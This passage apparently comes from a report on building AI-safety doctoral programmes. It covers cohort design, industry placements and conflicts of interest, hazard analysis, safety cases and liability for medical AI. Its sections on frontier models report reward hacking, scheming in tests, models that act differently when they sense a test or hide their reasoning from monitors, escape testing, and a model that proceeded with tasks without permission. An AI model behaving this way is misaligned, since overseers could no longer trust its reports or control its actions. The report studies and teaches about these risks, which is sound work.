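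The main difficulty is the small number of students in each discipline. Twelve students from eight disciplines is an average of one and a half from each. The only philosopher in a year has no classmate who can spot a weak argument in her thesis, but her examiners will expect it to satisfy other philosophers. York helps by letting students keep a base in their own department. In its plan submitted to UKRI, York also promised each student supervisors from several disciplines.

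SAS had a more extreme imbalance, with one legal project and 14 technical ones. One lawyer can explain liability to 14 engineers at a summer school but can't follow all their designs closely enough to change them. Giving the lawyer and one engineer the same case would help. For example, a network with a researcher testing software on an autonomous ship could ask its lawyer to study liability for that ship.

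Building a programme around one method avoids these problems. Students can check each other's proofs, shared courses can reach an advanced level, and the university needs supervisors in only one area. But the field may move on to other methods. King's and Imperial began teaching symbolic AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made text-generating neural networks the centre of public concern. Nobody can read a language model's rules one by one, as they can with a symbolic program.

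Symbolic methods are still useful alongside neural networks. For example, a simple set of rules could block any payment above £500 that an AI agent proposes, however the agent reached its decision. The London centre's more recent work on AI writing assistants also suggests that it has broadened its interests. Its failure to win a second grant may have had nothing to do with symbolic methods, since UKRI rejected 20 of the 32 shortlisted bids.

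Three disciplines are probably enough for a new programme with 12 places a year. Six computer scientists, three safety engineers and three lawyers would give everybody at least two colleagues who share their training, and the university could change the mix in later years. The university would have to reserve places for each discipline, so it would sometimes reject a better computer scientist to admit a lawyer. York's policy of taking the best candidates avoids that, but can't guarantee a mixed group.

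### Who chooses the project

A funder that fixes the projects in advance knows what it is paying for. It can ensure that somebody studies liability even if no applicant would have suggested it, and it can divide a large problem into pieces, but the pieces then depend on each other. If the researcher who builds the virtual worlds falls a year behind, the colleague who measures the coverage of those worlds has little to measure. When a researcher leaves, as happened in three of the 15 SAS posts, there may not be time for a replacement to finish the original project.

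Fixed projects can also go out of date. A plan written in 2018 for work that ended in 2023 could not have allowed for the arrival of large language models. A funder can reduce this risk by letting each researcher and supervisor rewrite the project at the end of the first year, as long as nobody else's work depends on the part they drop.

At King's, applicants for 2024 ranked up to three projects from a list or suggested one of their own, then wrote a proposal of three to four pages on their first choice. They could talk to a possible supervisor beforehand. Each listed project comes from an academic who wants to supervise it, so applicants who choose one avoid the common problem of proposing a project that nobody wants to supervise. But writing a good proposal takes knowledge of the research literature, which favours people whose professors have already shown them how. A nurse with ten years'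 experience of faulty hospital software might write a weaker proposal than they do, even with a better idea.

York's system suits the nurse because she can apply without a proposal or supervisor and hear from engineers and lawyers in her first months, before she settles on a topic. But she has to accept a four-year place without knowing who will supervise her or what she will study. Her topic will depend on her interests, the team she joins, and which datasets and case studies are available. A student who hopes to study deception in language models might find that the data come from ambulances and cars.

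York could reduce this risk by publishing, before it makes offers, which academics have room for a student next year and what they would be willing to supervise. Applicants could still change their minds, but nobody would move to York for a subject that the university can't teach.

### One site or a network

Students at one site can discuss problems as they come up. A philosopher who hears an engineer describe a warehouse robot as "safe" can ask her that afternoon what she means, while students in a network might have to wait months for the next meeting. King's and Imperial run a joint centre, but both universities are in London, and their students share training, an annual retreat and peer support.

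A network can bring together supervisors from several universities, which is a serious advantage when so few people can supervise a safety thesis. A country with one suitable professor at each of six universities could give each professor two students a year and train all 12 together, whereas any one of those universities could admit only two.

But those 12 students would be almost as isolated as ordinary doctoral students for most of the year. The SAS posts averaged about two per host organisation. If a network brought 15 researchers together for three separate weeks a year, at £1,500 per person each time, the meetings would cost £67,500 a year. That is £4,500 per researcher, nearly as much as UK tuition fees. If the organisers cut the meetings to save money, the 15 doctorates will be linked in name only.

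A single university may have only one or two people who can supervise a legal thesis on AI. If one of them takes a job elsewhere, several students lose their supervisor at once. A written agreement for a second university to take over supervision in an emergency costs almost nothing to arrange in advance.

### Placements and conflicts of interest

York's centre has 35 partners, many of which can host students on placements, which York calls research exchanges. The partners listed in the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance* include Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, the Welsh ambulance service and several regulators. The partners also supply data, case studies, guest lectures and access to their facilities, and some expect to offer graduates jobs. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the safety charity, supports placements at regulators and policymaking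 bodies in particular.

NATS, which runs air traffic control in UK airspace, is a partner in the SAINTS CDT because it expects to use more AI in systems that need safety approval. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, NATS research manager Sarah Dow says the programme will help train people who can deal with this growing use of AI. A student at NATS could see how controllers react when software suggests a route they dislike, which a published dataset would be unlikely to show.

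A partner can influence a student by supplying her data, helping to guide her research and offering her a job at the end. If she discovers that its system is unsafe, she has something to lose by writing it down. Her supervisor may too, since NATS and York had worked on joint projects for five years before the interview with Dow. This doesn't mean that NATS or any other partner has put pressure on a student, but a university should have rules in place before one does.

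Other UK centres give companies a larger role. The University of Edinburgh's centre for language technology named Google, DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft in its bid as partners that would suggest problems and host students. Under Heriot-Watt University's bid for a robotics centre, industrial partners would define problems for students and provide cash for studentships. If a student on placement at an AI developer studies that company's own model, the company controls the only copy of her evidence.

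Placements at regulators can also create conflicts of interest. York's partners include the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, as well as organisations that make or use healthcare software. A student might spend three months at the MHRA, learn how it judges applications, and then take a placement with a company that is about to apply. Or she might help the regulator assess a product from the company that pays part of her stipend.

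The simplest protection is to keep a student placed with a regulator away from any case involving a past, present or likely future host. This may be hard in a small industry where every company is a partner. Sending students to regulators is still worthwhile, because a placement lets them find out whether they like the work before they choose a job based on salary.

Before a student starts a placement at a company, the university and the company should sign an agreement. The agreement could let the company delay publication by 60 days to protect trade secrets or fix a fault, but not let it change the student's conclusions. At least one of her supervisors should have no funding from the company. She should also have a second source of data, so that she can finish her thesis if the company withdraws. The thesis should declare any money or job offer she has received from the company.

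York already asks students to write reflections on responsible AI after their placements, with help from an academic who leads that part of the training. The reflections are a good opportunity to ask about pressure, but a student who hopes to work for her host may not want to put a complaint in writing. She is more likely to mention it privately to someone outside her supervision team.

Placements also take time. A York student who spends three months at a company and six months mainly on courses would have 39 of her 48 months left for everything else. She loses less time to the placement if she collects data for her thesis there, but this also makes her more dependent on the host.

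A 60-day delay is too long if somebody could get hurt in the meantime. For example, a student on placement with an ambulance service might find that its software gives low priority to callers describing a stroke. The agreement should list whom to call that day at the service and the regulator, and guarantee that she will not lose her placement for reporting the fault.

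## Teaching safety engineering and machine learning together

A graduate who works on the safety of learned systems needs to find hazards, turn them into requirements for a model, build a safety case and keep that case up to date after release. An automatic emergency brake makes a good teaching example because students from any discipline can picture it. A camera films the road, a neural network picks out the pedestrians, and software decides whether to brake.

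### Finding the hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, suits learned systems because analysts use it to find unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A team starts by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. For a car, one hazard is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The software commands the brakes, the camera and network give the software information about what is on the road, and the driver can override both. The manufacturer belongs in the diagram too, because it sends out updates.

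The team then asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, which the table applies to the command to brake.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it when needed | The car drives into a man pushing a bicycle |
| The software gives it when it causes danger | The car brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway, and a lorry hits it from behind |
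| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes for a child when it is already too close to stop |
| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long | The car releases the brake when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van |

Finally, the team asks why each of these might happen. The car might release the brake because the network detects nobody while the van blocks the view, and the software then treats the road as clear. Every part has worked as designed, so an analysis of component failures could miss this. The driver may also contribute, if months of faultless braking have led her to stop watching the road.

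Beginners often list "the model is inaccurate" as a hazard, but this is a possible cause and leaves out who could get hurt. A teacher can ask what the car would do as a result, and keep asking until the student identifies a person in front of a moving vehicle.

The team records each hazard in a hazard log, along with who has to deal with it. As Feakins and colleagues explain, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and, if they can't, reduce its likelihood or severity. A bus company could eliminate this hazard on part of a route by using a road closed to pedestrians. Elsewhere it could add radar, which makes a collision less likely, or lower the speed limit, which makes a collision both less likely and less deadly. Some risk will remain, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. UK safety regulation expects companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they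 can stop making improvements only when the cost of a further one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

### Writing requirements for a model

A network that only labels images can't be trained to "avoid hitting pedestrians", because it doesn't control the car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn a safety requirement like this into requirements for how the network labels images.

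In their example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. Developers need to know what counts as correct, so one of the resulting requirements is that the box the network draws around a pedestrian can be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Others require the network to detect people with at least 93 per cent accuracy, in any pose and in all the lighting conditions the car will meet.

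An accuracy of 93 per cent sounds alarming, but the network processes many images of the same person. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that compensates for a network with 80 per cent accuracy by taking the majority result from several frames. A majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 98 per cent, if the errors were independent. But a network that misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss her in the next eight, so the extra frames help her very little. Students who have only studied average accuracy need to learn this early.

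Some errors are also worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph will annoy the driver behind, while reading it as 70 mph could kill someone. A single accuracy score counts the two errors equally, so the requirements have to distinguish between them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

A team using AMLAS starts with the hazards and builds a safety case for the learned component. The team can return to an earlier stage whenever it finds a problem.

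| Stage | What the team does | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet | The camera must find pedestrians, but radar shares some of the work |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into performance and robustness that it can measure | At least 93 per cent accuracy, in any pose |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Images from the height of the car's own camera, by day and night |
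| 4. Learning | Trains several models, tests them, chooses one and records why | A slightly less accurate network that runs fast enough in the car |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the chosen model, or prove things about it | Rare combinations, such as fog, ice and a car on the wrong side of the road |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the product, tests the whole system and plans how to monitor it | Test drivers on a closed track |

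*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe (2022)*, which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency brake, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence as the output. That is a lot of paperwork for a student project, but the method is worth learning for its data stage alone.

Suppose a network has to recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 16,856 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to almost 1.7 million. No team will collect them all, so developers have to say which combinations are missing and why the car is still safe. Hawkins and colleagues also mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from male patients. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem before anyone trained the model.

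The labels can be wrong too. In one study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists first labelled each image by majority vote. When they then settled their disagreements properly, the model's measured error fell by 30 per cent. A student might therefore gain more from a week spent checking labels with the doctors than from a month spent improving her network.

The team needs three separate datasets. Developers train the model on one and test it on another, but they never see the third, which independent testers use to try to break the model. If developers could see the images the model failed on, they might train it to handle those images without fixing the underlying weakness. Machine-learning graduates already know to keep test data separate, but they are less used to having a colleague whose job is to find the realistic images their model handles worst.

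Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Researchers have proved that a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft gives consistent advice across whole regions of its inputs. Proving anything useful about a network that processes camera images is much harder. A proof might show that changing each pixel of one photograph by less than 0.06 never changes the network's answer, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how the network performs in rain.

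AMLAS depends on somebody else having done the hazard analysis correctly. If that analysis overlooked wheelchair users, a team can complete all six stages and still build a car that is dangerous to them. A programme that teaches AMLAS without hazard analysis will produce graduates who can meet safety requirements but can't tell whether those requirements are right.

### Why testing is not enough

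A network could pass every test and still be too dangerous to use. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of encounters with pedestrians. If the encounters are independent, its chance of handling *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below some limit, engineers need to see the network handle *n* encounters without a failure. They must choose *n* large enough that a network failing at exactly the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

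To find the failure rate *p* that they can rule out with 95% confidence after *n* trials without a failure, engineers solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 such trials. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

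Pissoort's example of a camera that detects people correctly 99.9 per cent of the time shows how easily a short test can mislead. If a company tries the camera on 1,000 pedestrians, it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misses. A car with this camera that meets 50 pedestrians a day would miss one about every three weeks.

Even one missed pedestrian in 100,000 may be too many. If 100,000 cars each meet 20 pedestrians a day, they would miss 20 people a day at that rate. To show that it meets a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, the company would need three million hours of driving without such a failure, which would take one car 342 years of continuous driving.

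These numbers are also optimistic, because they assume independent trials under the conditions of real use. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in under three hours, but frames from one drive past the same few people are not independent, so they amount to far fewer than 300,000 trials. Tests in Arizona also provide little evidence of how the network will perform in snow in Leeds. And when the company retrains the network, the result is a new network that has not yet completed any failure-free trials.

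Engineers can partly solve this problem by adding a second sensor. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in a storm that blinds both, they will both miss the person at least once in 10,000 encounters, which is a hundred times worse. So engineers need to know why each sensor fails as well as how often, and tests alone may not reveal the reason.

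### Building a safety case and attacking it

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims underneath and evidence at the bottom. The diagram also shows the assumptions, which makes them easier to challenge.

| Part of the case | Example | How a critic might attack it |
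|---|---|---|
| Claim | The brake is acceptably safe in daylight on city streets, at up to 30 mph | Drivers will keep using it at dusk |
| Argument | The team found all the serious hazards and controlled each one | Nobody on the team uses a wheelchair or has asked anyone who does |
| Evidence | The system had no misses in 3,000 test encounters | Nearly all the pedestrians were adults, and the result allows up to one miss in 1,000 |
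| Assumption | The camera has a clear view | Lorries spray salt on windscreens all winter |

Students most often leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. They attach a test result and assume that the connection is obvious. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in a published example for frontier AI, which uses evidence alone to support a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, somebody still has to explain why it could not succeed at another.

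A company that wants to sell its product has a strong incentive to write a persuasive safety case and stop looking for problems. Engineers call the result "paper safety". A good class therefore has half the students write a safety case and gives the other half marks for every serious fault they find in it. The critics could also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them for its own use, but students learn a lot from arguing against themselves.

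### Keeping the case up to date

The safety argument for the emergency brake depends on the world staying roughly as it was when the team collected its data. If electric scooters become common, people riding them will cross the road faster and in a different posture from pedestrians. The team has to notice the change, add it to the hazard log and check whether the network recognises the riders.

Hawkins and colleagues want the system to check its assumptions while it runs. It can compare new images with the training data, check for unusual outputs and measure the light. In one of their examples, a self-driving car with a pedestrian detector designed for daylight hands control back to the driver when it gets dark. Students should object, because an idle driver is slow to take over. It would be safer for the car to slow down and stop somewhere sensible.

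According to Pissoort, the Safer Autonomous Systems network assigned one researcher to write safety-case claims that a vehicle can test as it drives. For example, a car could check that messages from other vehicles are arriving intact and quickly enough, and leave a bigger gap to the car in front if they aren't.

Engineers also have to work out which evidence still holds after each update. If the company retrains its network on more photographs taken at night, most of the hazard analysis still holds, but the old test results describe a network that is no longer in the car. Examiners could test this well by giving students a finished safety case, changing one thing and asking them to cross out everything they can no longer rely on.

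### What to teach about frontier models

Two older papers on the University of York's reading list for applicants show how machine-learning researchers approached these problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of "reward hacking" by a cleaning robot, which might switch off its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper also covered unwanted side effects, supervision when people can give only limited feedback, safe exploration and conditions that differ from training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) grouped the field's work into making models robust, monitoring them, aligning them and reducing risks from the systems around them.

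Both papers came out before ChatGPT, so students should read them as history. Reward hacking has since become a practical problem for developers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise against rewarding it during training, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer. Developers typically run these tests during training, before release and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

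OpenAI's framework gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instant or impossible to remedy. A safety engineer would question the "measurable" criterion, because a hazard can exist even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a separate list of risks that need more research, including models that deliberately underperform in tests.

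In a class on alignment, students can train a small language model on people's ratings of its answers, then tell it that seven times eight is 54 and see whether it agrees. People tend to prefer answers that flatter them, so training that makes a model more helpful can also make it less honest. Students who have only read about this often underestimate how easily it happens.

In a class on interpretability, students can record a model's internal activations while it gives true and false answers, and train a simple classifier to distinguish them. They should then test the classifier on a new subject. If all the false answers in training were about geography, the classifier may have learned to detect geography instead of falsehood. Testing it only on the same kind of data could miss this, just as testing a camera only on adults could miss its failures with children.

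### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute added safety cases to its research the same year. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, set out the institute's argument that such cases could help decision-makers, and described open questions about how to write them. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) announced an early attempt at a safety case addressing scheming, in which a model hides its abilities and goals from its developers.

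Researchers have mostly used two kinds of argument that a model is safe. In an "inability" argument, they use evidence from capability evaluations to argue that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. In a "control" argument, they argue that safeguards would prevent the harm. The inability argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI can't argue that a model it rates as Critical lacks serious hacking ability, so its safety case has to depend on safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

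OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases. According to The Indian Express, its guidelines include keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and setting alarms that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover how the company uses or releases a finished model.

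As of 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. The company now also has its strongest models try to escape the systems that contain them.

Outside assessors have begun to test some of the claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI:

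- training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers
- demanding tests do not provoke them into doing so
- they have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- if they planned it, their reasoning would be detectable

A student should notice that the third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fact that nobody has caught it means much less. The second claim has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

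### Whether the older methods carry over

Feakins and colleagues think much of the older method applies to frontier models. They object mainly that AI researchers test a finished model and declare it safe when they find nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a developer's case for safety to begin with decisions such as which chemistry papers to leave out of the training data.

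OpenAI's recent changes partly address this, since its guidelines now cover training and its reviews cover several stages. It is still unclear whether the resulting safety cases are any good. OpenAI doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

The numbers are the hardest part of safety engineering to transfer to machine learning. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is progress, but a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 cases in a million similar tasks. Unlike a camera, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. If it can, the 3/*n* rule doesn't help, because 300,000 clean trials would show only how the model behaves when it thinks someone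 is watching.

The usual definition of risk also fails for accidents that could end civilisation. Their severity is practically infinite, and so is the risk, however good the safeguards are. Feakins and colleagues suggest going back to what is "reasonably practicable". This only partly solves the problem, because engineers would still have to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, and no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

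Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases because he thinks they would damage people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, because an engineer whose bonus depends on a release will tend to find the evidence her case needs unless someone with equal access is paid to argue against it.

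The older industries have not finished adapting to machine learning either. The European aviation regulator's first usable guidance covered only applications that assist a person, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems (2023)*. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. In its first stage, a team describes the system's operating environment, but a chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and books flights has no single environment to describe.

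STPA is easier to apply to a language model when somebody has chosen a use for it. If a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes, its staff can apply STPA immediately. They can ask what happens if the summary leaves out an allergy, or if a doctor reads it too late. A developer that releases the same model to everyone cannot list every use, but it can still analyse the commands that it lets the model give.

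For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would proceed with a task without asking permission, according to press reports recounted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In STPA's terms, the model gave a command when doing so could be dangerous. An STPA analysis could have led OpenAI to require approval before the model touched anything outside its task, though it would not have shown how often the model acted without permission.

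Programmes should teach hazard analysis and safety cases to students who want to work on frontier models. They should also tell these students that nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Syllabuses for different students

Existing courses differ in emphasis. The University of York's reading list includes AMLAS, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and a paper on designing a safe learned system for treating sepsis. The centre at Manchester and Cambridge begins with machine learning, and the one at King's and Imperial concentrates on symbolic AI. Dan Hendrycks's online course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, covers accident models from safety engineering before robustness, monitoring and alignment.

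York's short courses teach engineers to write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, and teach regulators to review them. A doctoral programme should make its students do both, because people who have only written safety cases rarely know where to look for weaknesses in one.

An engineer who doesn't know machine learning should start by training models. She needs some programming, probability and linear algebra, but can leave the theory of why training works until later. A machine-learning graduate should start by studying accidents, preferably ones in which every component worked as intended. Both then need to practise the same skills on different exercises.

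| Skill | Exercise for an engineer new to machine learning | Exercise for a machine-learning graduate new to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Add a learned component to a system she has already analysed, and find what the old analysis misses | Watch nurses use a syringe pump for a day, then apply STPA to it |
| Writing requirements | Train a classifier with 93 per cent accuracy and find a group of people it nearly always misses | Write requirements for the pump without using the word "accuracy" |
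| Judging evidence | Train a model that does well on one hospital's data, then watch it fail on another's | Calculate how many clean trials a claim needs and what they would cost |
| Building a safety case | Attack a case for a language model | Write a case for a model she has trained, and let an engineer attack it |
| Updating the case | Retrain the model and decide which evidence still holds | Keep a hazard log through two updates |

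The engineer will probably find the exercises on data hardest, because a model can fail without any fault she can point to. The machine-learning graduate may find the syringe pump more frustrating. She is used to getting a score within minutes, and nobody can score her on a hazard she failed to think of.

Lawyers and philosophers can take a shorter version of this curriculum. They should train at least one model so that they know what developers can and can't control. They should also learn to read a safety case well enough to find its weakest assumption.

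After the separate exercises, an engineer and a machine-learning graduate could spend a term working together on one real system, such as software that helps an ambulance service decide which calls are urgent. The engineer should train the model and the machine-learning graduate should lead the hazard analysis, with each helping the other. They will finish sooner if each does the work they already know, but they will learn much less.

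## Teaching ethics, law and the communication of risk

A team can build hospital software that meets every safety requirement and still not know whether patients should face the remaining risk, who is legally liable if one of them dies, or how a tired doctor will interpret a warning. These are questions of ethics, law and risk communication, and software that recommends treatment for sepsis is a good case for teaching all three. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors disagree about the best treatment.

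### From specification to blame and compensation

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that moral and legal problems with autonomous systems often begin with the specification. Its authors include an engineer at Bosch, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher.

An autonomous system is hard to specify because its surroundings change, its behaviour is difficult to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to require human judgement. Its designers therefore specify less than they intend, and Burton and colleagues call the difference the "semantic gap".

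A medical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Its developers wanted to help doctors cure patients, but they could only specify a narrower goal. The software uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that should move the patient to a better state. It does not use the patient's history or anything missing from the hospital's electronic records. A doctor who can see that a patient already has too much fluid would stop giving more, but the software might still recommend it.

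People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it was likely. Suppose the AI Clinician recommends a dose that kills a patient. Its designers did not choose the dose and may have been unable to predict it, and the doctor who accepted it could not see how the software calculated it. They all helped to cause the death, but perhaps none of them deserves the blame. Burton and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap". They do not excuse negligent ignorance, so a company that skipped its tests would still be to blame.

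The patient's family may also find that nobody has to compensate them, a problem called the "liability gap". Blame and liability do not always fall on the same person or organization. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong, and a designer who ignored a colleague's doubts may deserve blame without owing anybody money.

Better specification would narrow the liability gap, because people can more easily foresee and control behaviour that they have specified. But part of the gap would remain however well the machine was engineered, because a hospital is legally liable for its employees' negligence and a machine can't be negligent.

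### What engineers can settle about the sepsis software

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted another published model that recommends the same two treatments. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant looked for ways vasopressor treatment could go wrong. One hazard was a sudden large change in dose, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack.

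The researchers compared the model's recommendations with the treatment that 2,160 patients had received. Doctors had made a very large change between one dose and the next for 3 per cent of the patients. The model recommended such a change for 35 per cent. After the researchers modified the model, the figure fell to 8 per cent.

This is a real improvement, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should use the model. The new rate is still more than twice the doctors' rate. No patient received the model's doses, so the comparison can't show whether more patients would have lived. The doctors' current dosing is also an uncertain standard, since Jia and colleagues cite evidence that it is not the best possible. Somebody has to decide whether an unproven chance of saving more lives justifies more frequent sudden changes in dose, and a machine-learning engineer has no special authority to do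 so.

Burton and colleagues point out two problems with testing software that advises doctors by following its advice for half the patients and comparing survival: the advice could seriously harm patients, and doctors may refuse to follow it when they consider it unwise. Jia and colleagues propose a more cautious arrangement, in which the doctor records her own recommendation before she sees the software's, then makes the final decision. Researchers can measure how often she changes her mind after seeing the software's recommendation, although a doctor in an emergency may resent the extra step.

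*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a separate study of the AI Clinician, defined four hazards. Students could compare the two lists and ask a nurse what both teams missed.

### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

An ethics assurance case has the same structure as a safety case, but its main claim is that using a system would be ethically acceptable. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried the method on Dora, software that holds routine telephone consultations with NHS patients. Its most common use is calling people after cataract surgery to find out whether they need to speak to a doctor.

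The test is whether anyone affected could reasonably object to the system, not counting objections made only to seek an advantage. The team lists how the system could benefit or harm each group and how it limits members' freedom to decide for themselves. The team then looks for people who bear risk without benefit, people who gain little and get no compensation, and people whose choices the system restricts too much.

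Kaas and colleagues found that Dora's risks to patients had received more attention than its risks to doctors. Trainees might lose the practice they get from routine calls, while other doctors might see only difficult patients and burn out sooner. An individual doctor generally can't refuse to use Dora, because the hospital makes that decision. She may still be blamed for its mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

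The benefits can also reach people who never use the software. Dora is unsuitable for patients who can't speak English, which puts them at a disadvantage. But one cataract service aimed to cut its average wait for a follow-up from six weeks to three or four after introducing Dora, so these patients might also see a doctor sooner.

These findings came from four workshops that did not yet include patient representatives, though Kaas and colleagues planned to bring in more people. A judgement about what patients could reasonably reject is much more convincing when patients help to make it. At least two of the authors also work for the company that makes Dora.

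Students could begin an ethics assurance case for the sepsis software with a table like this one.

| Who | What they might gain | What they might suffer | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A better dose, and perhaps survival | A dangerous dose | Often too ill to answer |
| Doctor | A second opinion at three in the morning | Blame for following the advice, or for ignoring it | She can reject a dose, but not the hospital's decision to install the software |
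| Nurse | Clearer instructions | More changes of dose to make, and a share of the blame | Hardly |
| Hospital | Shorter stays and lower costs | Claims for compensation | Yes, before it buys |
| Developer | Sales | Lawsuits and a damaged reputation | Yes |

The hospital and the developer can refuse most easily, and neither will be lying in the intensive care bed.

Consent is particularly hard to obtain because a newly altered mental state is one of the warning signs of sepsis that Jia and colleagues list. A doctor can't explain machine learning to a confused patient and wait for an answer. An ethicist might propose that people who have survived sepsis help set the rules in advance, and that relatives be allowed to request treatment without the software. The ethicist should also ask whether the patients whose records trained the model agreed to this use.

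Burton and colleagues recommend settling disagreements through reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise either until the two are consistent. For example, a team might hold that software should never recommend a dose that no doctor would give. Someone then describes a patient with a rare heart condition for whom an unusual dose is the best hope. The team can give up the principle, add an exception or accept that this patient will be worse off.

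The method makes people state their assumptions, but a like-minded group can agree and still be wrong. It also takes time, and Burton and colleagues admit that teams would need limits to keep up with the technology.

They have little patience with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless the driver steers it towards one other person. Designers of self-driving cars try to avoid such situations by making the car drive cautiously. A class would learn more by discussing whether a car should cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, which designers have to decide.

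### Who is liable

Suppose the sepsis software recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor accepts it and the patient dies. If the doctor was negligent, English law makes the hospital pay as her employer, even if the hospital did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. But if she reasonably trusted the software, she was not negligent. The software can't be negligent either, because it is not a legal person. The family could still argue that the hospital chose or maintained the software carelessly, but they would have to prove it.

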